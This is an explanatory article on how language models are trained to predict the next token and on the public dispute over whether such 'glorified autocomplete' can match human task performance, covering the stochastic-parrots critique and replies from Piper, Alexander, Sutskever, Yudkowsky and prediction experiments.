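# Can next-token prediction match human task performance without human-like reasoning? The "glorified autocomplete" dispute

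## What next-token prediction is, and how a predictor becomes an assistant

A large language model is a program that takes text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar chatbots run on such models. Companies build them by first training a very large network of simple computing units to predict text, most of it from the web, and then training the network further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Because the first step resembles a phone keyboard suggesting words, critics call the whole thing "glorified autocomplete", and many of them conclude that it cannot understand or reason. Others hold that prediction on this scale, with the further training and with tools, can enable a machine to match human performance on most tasks, even if its methods are nothing like a person's.

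### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 used a list of 50,257 tokens, according to the lecture slides in UT Austin's *How models are made*. In English, a token is usually about a word long. German words split into more tokens. In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

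For each token on the list, the model computes a conditional probability, P(next token | text so far), where the bar means "given". Jurafsky and Martin's running example is the fragment "So long and thanks for", with the list cut to four tokens to keep the sums readable. A model might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Strictly speaking, next-token prediction produces only this set of probabilities over the list, which add up to 1.

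Training scores those probabilities against real text using a loss, which Jurafsky and Martin define as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token had probability 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. If it had probability 0.01, the loss is about 4.6, more than forty times as much. The loss is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss. In the example above, the loss is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.5 if it continues with "that".

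The training program averages this loss over a batch of text. It then calculates how much each of the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, contributed to the error, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. It repeats this batch after batch, through trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at every position is the token that actually comes next.

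A trained network only produces probabilities. A small routine turns them into text by picking one token, adding it to the end of the text and feeding the longer text back into the network. Once "all" has been added, the model might now assign a probability of 0.77 to "the". This repeats until the routine picks a special token that marks the end.

Always taking the most probable token gives generic and repetitive prose, so most systems sample, which means they draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The popular description of a chatbot as a machine that always prints the most likely next word is therefore slightly off. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, the 0.44 on "all" becomes 0.59, at 0.1 it becomes 0.95, and at 10 the four candidates become almost equally likely. In use, the model continues from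 its own output, including any mistakes, whereas in training it always gets the true text so far, and this difference matters for long answers.

### A word-pair counter, a phone keyboard and a transformer

The simplest machine that completes text is a table of counts. Jurafsky and Martin build one from 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. The word "I" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so P(want | I) is 827 divided by 2,533, or about 0.33. The table predicts each word from only the one before it. When Jurafsky and Martin make such a table from Shakespeare and sample from it, they get lines like "he is this palpable hit the King Henry", which are meaningless as a whole even though each word plausibly follows the last.

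Counting longer runs of words improves prediction, but only up to a point. For text from the *Wall Street Journal*, the average loss per word works out to 6.87 with no context, 5.14 with one preceding word and 4.69 with two. Longer runs are too rare to count reliably. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, 29,066 of them different, which makes 844 million possible pairs and roughly 7 × 10^17 possible runs of four. Almost none of those four-word runs occur in his works, so a table built from them mostly copies. After "It cannot be", the table has only six possible continuations, and one sentence it produced, "It cannot be but so", appears word for word in *King John*. The table has no way to treat a new sentence as similar to an old one.

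Phone keyboards first used tables like this to predict words. Microsoft's SwiftKey later switched from counts of word sequences to small recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of the text from word to word. In *Privacy-Preserving Transformers*, Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues (2025) then built a successor using a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, cut down to four layers and about 6 megabytes to run on a phone. In short typing sessions, it scored about 17 per cent on next-word prediction, roughly one percentage point better than the network then in service. Fortune (2023) reported that the iPhone's new autocorrect would also use a transformer language model.

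The comparison with autocomplete is more accurate than its critics tend to allow. Engineers can now use the same kind of network for phone autocomplete and chatbots, and train both on the same loss, but the models differ greatly in size. The keyboard model in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (2019) had 1.4 million parameters and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Outsiders who reverse-engineered Apple's keyboard model estimated that it had 34 million parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 5,000 times as many as Apple's model, and the largest models today have trillions.

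Unlike the word-pair table, a transformer applies many layers of computation to all of the preceding text. Each token first becomes a list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3), and the lists then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's list with information from the tokens before it. The network calculates how much weight to give each of those earlier tokens anew for each text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate this with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy". Through attention, the list for "it" can take in information from "class", whereas a word-pair table would predict the next word from "it" alone. After the last layer, the network turns the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

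Training adjusts a transformer's weights to compute whatever lowers the loss, and nobody writes in a table of which word follows which. Because similar contexts tend to produce similar lists of numbers, the transformer can assign sensible probabilities to the continuation of a sentence that no one has written before, where counting word sequences fails.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is trained only on next-token prediction over a large body of text. Few people have used one. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes installing the base version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on her laptop and typing "who was the president in 1880". Instead of answering, GPT-2 continued the sentence with an invented figure who was "the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year". When she added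 "answer in iambic pentameter", it continued that too as if it were part of a story, and moved on to the papers of a Mrs. Taylor. A current assistant, given the same request, produced verse that opened with Rutherford B. Hayes, who was president in 1880.

GPT-2 lacks the later training, but it is also tiny and old, as Piper admits, and its size and age explain some of the nonsense in the example. A strong base model can often give the right answer if the user arranges the text so that an answer is the natural continuation. Jurafsky and Martin do this by putting "Q:" before the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species* and "A:" after it. "Charles" then gets a high probability, and once "Charles" has been added, so does "Darwin". The information was already in the weights, but a base model does not reliably answer a question just because someone asks it.

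Fine-tuning on instructions supplies that tendency. Engineers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each with a good response, such as requests to translate a sentence, label a review as positive or negative, or say who first won a certain prize. They then continue the training on this collection. The loss is the same as before, except that the program computes it only on the tokens of the response, with the instruction as context. Without this step, an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old returned a second request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which is a reasonable way to continue a list of exercises.

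Reinforcement learning changes the training target from the next token to a high-scoring response. The model writes a complete response, the response is scored, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. In one version, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns to imitate their rankings and provides the score. In another, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, such as whether a sum is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) credits recent advances in machine reasoning primarily to next-token prediction followed by reinforcement learning. This training can also make a model seem much more useful. UT Austin's slides cite an OpenAI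 experiment in which human raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The raters judged helpfulness on one set of prompts, so their preference is only weak evidence of general ability.

Chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Users first got it by including worked examples in the prompt, and developers now train models to produce it by default. One of the textbook's examples is a school problem about Herman, who feeds his birds half a cup of food each morning and half a cup each afternoon through December, January and February. The worked solution adds 31, 31 and 28 to get 90 days, adds the two halves to get one cup a day, and then gives a total of 90 cups. Because each token goes back into the input, the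 model can use the 90 from the first step when it reaches the last. The network can therefore spread a calculation over many passes, storing intermediate results in the text.

Scaffolding is the software around the model, which can give it tools, memory, repeated attempts and checks. The textbook describes an early example called ReAct, in which the model is asked what device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program the remote was designed for. The model's output includes the line "Search[Front Row]". The surrounding software treats this as a command, runs the search and pastes the result into the text, in this case a notice that no such page exists. The model then outputs a search for "Front Row (software)", which succeeds, and it answers that the keyboard's function keys can control the program. In current usage, an agent is a model in this kind of loop, where commands may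 also edit files or run programs. Scaffolding doesn't change the model's weights, as pretraining and post-training do. Prompts, tools and search results change only the network's input text, and their effect ends when that text is removed.

### Three meanings of "next-token predictor"

Whether an assistant is still a next-token predictor depends on which of three things the phrase refers to. People on both sides of the public dispute over "autocomplete" switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph.

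"Next-token prediction" can refer to the training objective. Boris the Brave's blog post *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) uses the term this way, but only for base training. In this sense, the term fits a base model completely and an assistant only in part. Instruction fine-tuning still minimises next-token loss, so the term can be extended to it. Reinforcement learning rewards whole responses for being preferred or correct, so the term doesn't fit it.

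The label can also refer to the form of the output. At every stage, all these systems produce probabilities for the next token, pick a token and repeat. Jurafsky and Martin write of both training and question-answering that "it's all just predicting tokens", and they extend the point to agents, whose commands are more tokens to generate. The label is true of all current assistants in this sense, but the meaning of "predicting" has shifted. A base model's probability of 0.44 for "all" is an estimate of how a text found in the world would continue. After reinforcement learning, the probability need not be an estimate about any such text, and is closer to a setting for how often the system should produce that token.

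Last, "next-token prediction" can refer to the process inside the model, as when someone says that a chatbot merely works out which words tend to follow which. This is a claim about what the layers compute, which can't be determined from the training objective or the form of the output. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference from "its pretraining minimised prediction error" to "all it does is predict tokens, so it cannot reason". They argue that people who make this inference ignore the later training and mistake the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Scott Alexander makes the second point in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), where he calls the error "a confusion of levels". Pointing out the fallacy does not show that a model reasons. The same training might produce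 a system with only shallow word associations, so one would have to examine the system's internal workings to find out.

The exchange under Piper's article shows how easily people confuse these senses. Piper wrote that assistants are not simply next-token predictors, since prediction was only the first stage of their training. A reader replied that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, and that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of its predictions. Piper was right about the training objective and the reader was right about the output, but neither point bears directly on the process that produces the output. All three senses hold for the word-pair counter, because its counts are the solution to the training objective, the source of the output and the whole of the process. Much of the force of "autocomplete" comes from assuming the same is true of a transformer,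 where the third sense has to be established separately.

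## The argument that language models are only autocomplete

### Where the phrases come from

By 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was comparing language models to the text completion on a phone. In Undark's *Why Mastering Language Is So Difficult for AI* he described GPT-3 as "an autocomplete system that predicts next words and sentences". He said GPT-3 had taken in so much text that it could mimic something on almost any topic, and he thought a parrot was a fair metaphor because nobody supposes that parrots understand what they repeat. A year later, in GZERO Media's *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*, he called chatbots "auto complete on steroids". He said they analyse how words relate to each other, not how things in the world do. His example was a system that said Elon Musk had died in a car crash in March 2018. Other people had died in Teslas and Musk ran Tesla, so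 the words were associated, although plenty of text showed that Musk was alive.

The phrase "glorified autocomplete" has no clear originator and often appears in replies from people who reject it. Andrew Gelman's *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023) quotes the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton attributing it to unnamed "people". Gelman is a statistician. R&D World reported that Hinton traced the "just autocomplete" objection to the "symbolic AI camp", researchers who want to build intelligence from explicit symbols and rules. Marcus is close to that camp because he wants to combine such rules with neural networks. Variants of the phrase include "spicy autocomplete" and "souped-up autocomplete".

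*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) introduced the term "stochastic parrot" for a machine that produces fluent language by chance-governed ("stochastic") selection. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, wrote the paper with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

### What the parrots paper claimed

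Most of the paper is about the energy that ever larger models use, web-sized datasets that nobody can document, and the biases that models learn from those datasets. Its claims about understanding take up only a few paragraphs.

Bender and her co-authors define a language model as any system trained to predict a piece of text from the text around it. The definition covers tables of word counts, Google's BERT (which fills gaps in sentences), and GPT-3. They describe real advances from one kind to the next, but say that all are still language models in this sense, differing in the size of their training data and the reach of their influence.

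"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) gives two reasons for denying that language models understand language. The first is that models had relied on accidental cues in test questions, which researchers showed by editing the questions to remove the cues. The second, from an earlier paper by Bender and Koller, is that a language pairs forms with meanings, and training text supplies only the forms. The evidence about cues concerns particular models and tests from before 2021, so it may not apply to later ones. The argument from form applies to any system that learns from text alone, however well it performs, but whether it is sound depends on what meaning is.

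Bender and colleagues call a language model a "stochastic parrot" that works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". They say that its text has no basis in an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. They infer this from the training data, which never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and from the machine's inability to do so. This is a fair reason to doubt that the machine intends to communicate, but a weaker reason to deny that it has a model of the world, because a system might build one from text without ever having had a listener. Settling that question would require examining the machine's internal workings, which Bender and colleagues do not report doing.

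Salvaggio (2026), an artist and critic, is sympathetic to the passage, but after going through it line by line he finds some of its sentences hard to apply to current chatbots. He observes that web text is full of people sharing thoughts with listeners, though he thinks it carries only the surface of that exchange, not the intent. He finds the claim about the reader's state of mind hardest to apply, since human feedback now tunes a model's responses to an imagined reader.

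"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" accepts that language models can perform well on tests, but complains that a large model could "cheat its way through tests meant to require language understanding". Several of the harms it warns about depend on output good enough to convince people. Its examples include services that write term papers, extremist message boards filled with invented members, and a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a translation system turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The paper also warns that fluent translations could hide similar errors in longer passages.

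### What its authors wrote in 2026

Bender and Mitchell returned to the metaphor in 2026, Bender in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* and Mitchell in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*. By then their views had diverged. In her January 2026 article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender denies that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, she and Alex Hanna, in their 2025 book, treat applying words such as "understanding", "reasoning" and "belief" to language models as fundamentally confused and call the models "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete".

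Mitchell narrowed the parrot claim to language models. In the passages that the LessWrong post and its readers quote, she excludes "AI systems", the larger products built around those models. She also rejects the idea that a parrot repeats its training text word for word. The model learns which pieces of text tend to occur in which sequences, then parrots "smaller spans of text" that are probable continuations. Chance is involved both in training, which adjusts the weights using random samples of the data, and in generation, when the system samples each token.

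Mitchell adds that the phrase was meant to name the logical error of hearing fluent language, associating it with intelligence and concluding that the machine is intelligent. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* objects that the original phrase had no such purpose. The 2021 text favours Mitchell, because the parrot sentence is in a subsection headed "Coherence in the Eye of the Beholder" and begins by contrasting what a language model is with how it may seem to someone observing its output.

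Salvaggio made much the same distinction as Mitchell. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, he wrote that he was "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for agentic systems, in which several model-driven processes work together. He now calls these systems "stochastic flocks".

### The argument in four premises

People who use these phrases seldom write out the argument behind them. In full, it runs like this:

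1. Training teaches the system to predict the next token.
2. So predicting the next token is all the system does.
3. A system that only predicts tokens does not understand or reason.
4. A system that does not understand cannot do the work of a person who does.

The first three premises are enough to conclude that a chatbot doesn't understand. Concluding that it cannot replace a lawyer or a programmer also requires the fourth, which, unlike the others, anyone can test by giving the chatbot that work.

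Bender and colleagues claim only that language models lack understanding. They base this more on the gap between form and meaning than on prediction, so their claim could hold even if being "trained to predict" did not mean that a model "only predicts". An earlier paper by Bender and Koller also used a theory of meaning to predict performance. A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* recalls it saying that completing "Three plus five equals" correctly was beyond "any pure LM". That claim has long since proved wrong.

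Marcus asserts the first three premises outright, at least about the models of 2022 and 2023, but his claims about work are more qualified. He told GZERO Media that language models are "arguably the most versatile AI technique that's ever been developed" and also the least reliable one ever to reach the mainstream. He suspected that GPT-4's good exam results came from old exam papers in its training data. According to the LessWrong post, he also put the chance that current approaches would fail to scale up to general intelligence at about 90 per cent, and he offers this as an empirical estimate. Evidence about what the systems can do can therefore strengthen or weaken his position, whereas it can't affect the position of someone who rules out understanding by definition.

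Many others accept the label without drawing any conclusion about what work the models can do. *In defense of stochastic parrots* says only that parrots don't understand words "the way that we humans do". In *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison saw merit in the objection that the technology is "just spicy autocomplete" and agreed that it is not intelligent as people are, but he continued to call it AI. He later disowned the post as clumsily written. Salvaggio defines a stochastic parrot as a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability, a description that a machine could fit while doing a job perfectly.

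Gelman's description of his own work counts against the fourth premise. He writes that he spends a lot of his time in research meetings doing "glorified autocomplete" himself, in the style of a well-trained chatbot. If he is right, some of a professional's work may not require the professional's understanding, and a system without that understanding might do it too.

Critics who call language models autocomplete make different claims, so a defender can refute one and leave the others unanswered. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates seven claims that people make under the one label. Some concern the machinery, such as the claim that a language model is only a Markov chain (a process that picks each next state from fixed probabilities given the current one). Others concern reasoning, robustness to unfamiliar cases, fixed weights, or goals. Two of the claims, that reasoning requires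 being answerable to other people for what one says and that it requires consciousness or a soul, would stand however much the technology improved. The post reasonably complains that critics who lose on one claim can move to another without admitting it. Supporters of the technology can also blur the claims together, by refuting the Markov chain claim and treating the whole objection as refuted.

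The Markov claim also depends on what "current state" means. If it means the last word or two, the claim describes the word-pair counter and not a transformer. If it means everything in the model's input, the claim is true of any model with a fixed maximum input, but it doesn't specify how the model gets its probabilities. GPT-3 has to compute them by some method, because its 50,257 tokens allow about 10^47 different ten-token inputs, far too many to store probabilities for each.

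### From "trained to predict" to "only predicts"

The fullest public exchange about the second premise began in June 2025 with Tyler Austin Harper's Atlantic article, *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*. Harper wrote that language models do not think when they produce text, and only make "statistically informed guesses" about which word is likely to come next. Harper concluded from this that the models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". A blogger who quoted the line about guesses in *AI and the Man Behind the Curtain* called this kind of description an oversimplification that still gets quickly to the heart of the matter.

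Much of the article is about salesmanship. Slashdot's *'AI Is Not Intelligent'* reproduced a passage on how Mark Zuckerberg went from selling human friendship on Facebook to selling AI friends. Denying that the models understand is enough to criticize that product, since someone looking for a friend presumably wants to be understood. But according to Kelsey Piper in The Argument, Harper also kept promoting the article as a rebuttal to the claim that AI would soon transform employment. That rebuttal needs the fourth premise, which doesn't follow from either the statement about guessing words or the one about understanding.

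Piper's 2026 reply called the autocomplete description "highbrow misinformation", the philosopher Joseph Heath's term for claims that are rarely false on a technicality but always misleading. She argued mainly from post-training. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* also holds that reinforcement learning is proving the critics wrong. This argument corrects the first premise but doesn't challenge the inference from how a system was trained to how it works. A critic can still say that the system learned to predict tokens and then to please its makers, so that is all it does. Piper comes close to saying this herself when she describes the models, more accurately than Harper in her view, as machines that interpret a text and pick the response their makers would most approve of. Her description also presents what training rewarded as what the machine does.

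She also asked how a device that can only produce the most likely token could write deliberately surprising text on request, as current models do. Likelihood depends on context, and after an instruction to write something unpredictable, an odd sentence is a likely continuation. The example is therefore compatible with prediction, though it does refute the idea that these models always fall back on commonplace phrases.

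The reader who replied to Piper that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution added that almost all the information sits in the base model anyway. The remark about the distribution would have been true whatever the later training had done. The probability of a whole text equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

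Anything that writes, including a person, has some probability of producing each token next, and anything that changes how it writes changes those probabilities. Learning calculus, for example, changes what a student is likely to write after "the derivative of x² is". Unlike a person, a language model calculates these probabilities explicitly, but we can't infer from this how it arrives at them. A program that adds two numbers and then gives probability 1 to the next digit of the sum would be a next-token predictor that does arithmetic.

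Piper's second argument relied on what Claude could do, regardless of how it did it. While she drafted the article, Claude found and installed GPT-2 for her in less than five minutes. It was also modifying a video game for her, and when the game crashed, it found her screenshot of the error message, read it, and fixed the fault. The same reader reported a worse experience. When he asked Claude to add a major feature to a program, it introduced bugs that took so long to find that he at best broke even on time. He also asked why, if the tools were so good, there was no flood of new software. Two anecdotes settle little, but they are relevant to the fourth premise, and here the two sides disagreed about it directly.

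### Evolution and the predicting brain

After reading those comments, Scott Alexander supported his charge of confused levels with two parallels in Astral Codex Ten. Every human faculty is in some way a product of evolution's selection for survival and reproduction, yet a person working on a sum is not thinking about sex, even unconsciously as a step in the calculation. Similarly, a monk can take a vow of celibacy even though evolution built his brain for reproducing.

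Alexander's other parallel, predictive coding, is closer to how language models work. This neuroscience theory holds that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts itself to reduce the error. On this theory, a child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". If the theory is right, human thought also grew out of training on prediction, yet nobody concludes from this that people only predict. Alexander concludes that people are predictors of sense data on any level where AIs are next-token predictors. As an example of what happens inside a model, he cites Anthropic's finding that Claude places line breaks by rotating curved shapes in a six-dimensional space.

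The evolutionary parallel works against the second premise even if brains and transformers have nothing else in common, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that the general inference "selected for X, therefore only does X" is invalid. A commenter on *Against LLM Reductionism*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar argument from physics, comparing "just token predictors" with the statement that physical law determines human decisions. But physical law governs rocks as well, so showing that a true description at one level leaves room for reasoning at another gives no evidence that any reasoning is there.

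The parallels are looser at other points, some of which Alexander concedes. He admits that the comparison with evolution mixes up two levels, because the counterpart of evolution is the company looking for profit, and the counterpart of next-token training is learning within one lifetime. He doesn't discuss another difference, which is that next-token training scores every output, while evolution selects for offspring over a whole life. A critic can therefore fairly say that predicting tokens is the base model's job when it completes a sum, in a way that reproduction is not the job of a person doing arithmetic. That still doesn't settle how the model makes its predictions.

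Predictive coding is a theory about the brain, not an established description of all learning, and Alexander himself calls the match "very close (not exact)". A commenter at Astral Codex Ten pointed out that people generate and evaluate as well as predict. People also act on the world. A child can drop a cup to see what happens, while a base model learns from a fixed body of text. Some philosophers and scientists think that understanding cause and effect requires that kind of intervention. The contrast is weaker for an assistant trained with reinforcement learning, which produces whole answers and learns from their scores, and weaker still for an agent that runs a program and reads the error message.

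Similar pressure also does not guarantee similar results. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, as saying that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". Alexander writes that the inside of a model "probably looks like a world-model, the same as yours". The parallels make that possible, but showing that it is probable would require evidence from the models. He accepts that human and machine algorithms will differ, sometimes in important ways, and attributes the differences to what each had to predict.

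### What the objective does predict

The first premise of the autocomplete argument, taken alone, is still useful because it supports predictions about behaviour, some of which follow from the arithmetic of the loss. Suppose that 70 per cent of the texts on some question repeat a popular mistake and 30 per cent give the truth. A base model that assigns the two continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. One that assigns 0.01 to the mistake and 0.99 to the truth has an average loss of 3.2. Unless the earlier text shows which kind of writer produced it, training penalises the second model for favouring the truth. Base training therefore pulls a model towards what people write, even when it is false.

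Several of the critics' expectations depend only on the fact that language models are trained to predict text. Bender and colleagues expected models to reproduce and amplify the stereotypes in their training text. They also cited work showing that attackers could extract people's personal details from a language model, and that larger models were more susceptible. Marcus told Undark in 2022 that GPT-3 might name Donald Trump as the current president more readily than Joe Biden, because the training text probably mentioned Trump in that role more often. Before GPT-4 came out, he correctly predicted that it would continue to invent facts. Later training can weaken such tendencies, and a search tool can supply newer facts, but knowing the training objective gave critics more reason to expect these problems.

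In the same interview, Marcus also said that a person can work out that Thomas Edison is not the president because Edison is dead, but that GPT-3 "cannot make that inference". He may have been right about GPT-3, but the training objective is no reason to expect that inability. Dead people don't hold office in the news, in biographies or in most fiction, so a model that had learned this rule would predict that text better than one that had not.

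## How much ability accurate prediction demands

The point about Edison applies to far more than presidents. Text records what people know and what they have worked out, so a system that knew the same things and could do the same working would predict it better. Defenders of language models build an argument of their own on this idea. They seldom write it out in full either, but it needs four premises:

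1. Predicting text well demands the abilities that produced the text.
2. Post-training and scaffolding turn those abilities into finished work.
3. The system's methods need not be human ones.
4. Competence depends on how reliably and how generally a system succeeds, whatever its method.

If all four premises hold, a machine that starts as a text predictor can match people on most tasks without reasoning as they do. This is the performance argument. Its conclusion could still be true if premise 1 were false, because later training might add abilities that the machine did not learn from prediction, but prediction would then explain much less of its performance.

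The word "demands" in premise 1 could mean that knowing arithmetic or medicine would lower a model's loss, or that training on that loss produces the knowledge. The first claim is easy to show, but the second depends on the network, the data and the length of training.

### The last page of a detective story

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known case for premise 1 in 2023. He described a long detective novel, full of characters and clues, in which the detective names the murderer on the last page. A model that can predict that name, he argued, must have understood the story. He said in an interview that year, quoted in The New Atlantis, that what it means to predict the next token well enough is "a much deeper question than it seems".

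How much ability this takes depends on how accurate "well enough" has to be. Suppose the novel has six suspects. A model that treats them alike gives the murderer a probability of one in six, for a loss of 1.79. A model that knows only the genre's conventions, such as that the first person arrested is rarely guilty, might reach 0.4, for a loss of 0.92. One that follows the clues might reach 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. In this example, about half of the total reduction in loss comes from knowing the conventions, without following the clues.

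Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, went further in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argued that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, in reply to people who thought that a system trained on human text had no reason to become smarter than the humans who wrote it. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. The writer can pick 59 and 61 and multiply them to get 3,599, but the predictor sees 3,599 first and has to factor it. Similarly, scientists write down the results they observed, while a model has to predict them from the description of the experiment. Yudkowsky, borrowing a phrase from Sutskever, says that a text predictor has to learn "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow".

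*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the website of the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, has an example closer to ordinary text. A hospital report describes a patient who became confused and shaky on the third day, and continues "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". The doctor copied the next word from the laboratory's result, but the model has to estimate it from the symptoms. If the model gives "elevated" a probability of 0.7 and "normal" 0.2, and the next word is "normal", the loss is 1.61, and training strengthens whatever in the network favoured "normal". Over many thousands of reports, this should produce weights that reflect how illness works.

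Some uncertainty will remain, however good the model gets, if the half of the report it has read doesn't contain enough to settle the matter. A doctor who had read only that half would be limited too. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) separates uncertainty that more context would remove from uncertainty inherent in the task, and derives an upper limit on reliability that no model can exceed.

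Yudkowsky also called it "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs train on a task harder than being an actual human. This claim drew the most serious objection in the comments on *GPTs are predictors not imitators*. One commenter replied that brains predict too, and that predicting every signal from the retina perfectly would be as hard as predicting every word on the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky had compared a perfect score on the machine's task with an ordinary score on the human one. He agreed that the broader comparison would be false but said he hadn't meant it, only that the training task keeps rewarding improvement past the human level.

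That narrower claim is right, but it concerns what training rewards, which can differ greatly from what a model learns. A model that could factor very large numbers would have a lower loss on the list of primes, yet Yudkowsky himself says that GPT "obviously" won't learn to do it. Other commenters saw no reason to think that networks of a realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, would come close to the extreme predictive ability in his examples.

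### People against small models

If predicting text took the same abilities as writing it, people should predict it well. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was the first to measure how well they do, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and revealed the correct letter after each guess. The person got 89 of 129 letters right, counting spaces as letters, and made most mistakes at the beginnings of words and syllables. In another version, the person kept guessing until each letter was right, and needed only one guess for 79 of 102 letters.

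Shannon then varied how much of the text the guesser knew. With no preceding letters, guessing a space is the best strategy and is right 18 per cent of the time. With 100 preceding letters, his subject guessed right the first time in 80 cases out of 100. From such scores, he estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of uncertainty per letter. Bits measure the same thing as the loss, with logarithms to base 2. A guesser who knew nothing about English would face 4.75 bits, equivalent to choosing among 27 equally likely symbols. Shannon's range is equivalent to choosing among about 1.5 to 2.5. He attributed his subjects' success to their familiarity with words, idioms, clichés and grammar.

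Seventy years later, *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with models. Sixty participants, most of them paid 30 dollars an hour or connected with the researchers' laboratory, worked through random web pages and guessed each next token. They got 29 per cent of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 got 56 per cent right, and a GPT-Neo model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice made little difference, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, still scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

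Guessing one token doesn't show what probabilities a person would give the others, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second experiment to estimate people's loss. Because nobody can state 50,000 probabilities, 54 participants saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by a small version of GPT-2, and chose one of eleven percentages for how likely each was to be real. From 1,640 comparisons, the researchers estimated that people's loss was higher than small GPT-2's. This result is weaker than the guessing game's because some players found the scoring confusing and people are bad at putting exact numbers on their confidence. Unfamiliarity with tokens may also have hurt players in the guessing game, where the gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens.

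Even so, people lost at prediction to models whose own writing soon became incoherent. GPT-2, for example, invented a president for Kelsey Piper. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and benefits from knowing anything that helps distinguish them, including rare surnames and the conventions of particular websites. A system can therefore be superhuman at prediction without being an adequate writer.

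This counts against a simple reading of premise 1. A model can reach a better average than any person in the study without the abilities that people use to write, because much of the average depends on spelling, word frequency and stock phrases. The premise is more plausible for tokens that depend on a calculation, a diagnosis or a clue.

### Why hard skills come late

Tokens that require a calculation are rare, so they barely affect the average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires a calculation, and a model learns to do it, raising its probability for the right token from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls from 2.30 to 0.11, but the average loss over all 10,000 tokens falls by only about 0.00022.

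Shlegeris and colleagues measured an average loss of about 2.5 on held-out text for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Learning the calculation would reduce that loss by less than 0.01 per cent. The gap between GPT-J and a model about a fifth of its size was roughly 0.36, some 1,600 times as large as that reduction. Models therefore tend to learn common words and grammar long before arithmetic, and a model can seem nearly fully trained, judging by its average loss, while it still lacks the skills its users want most.

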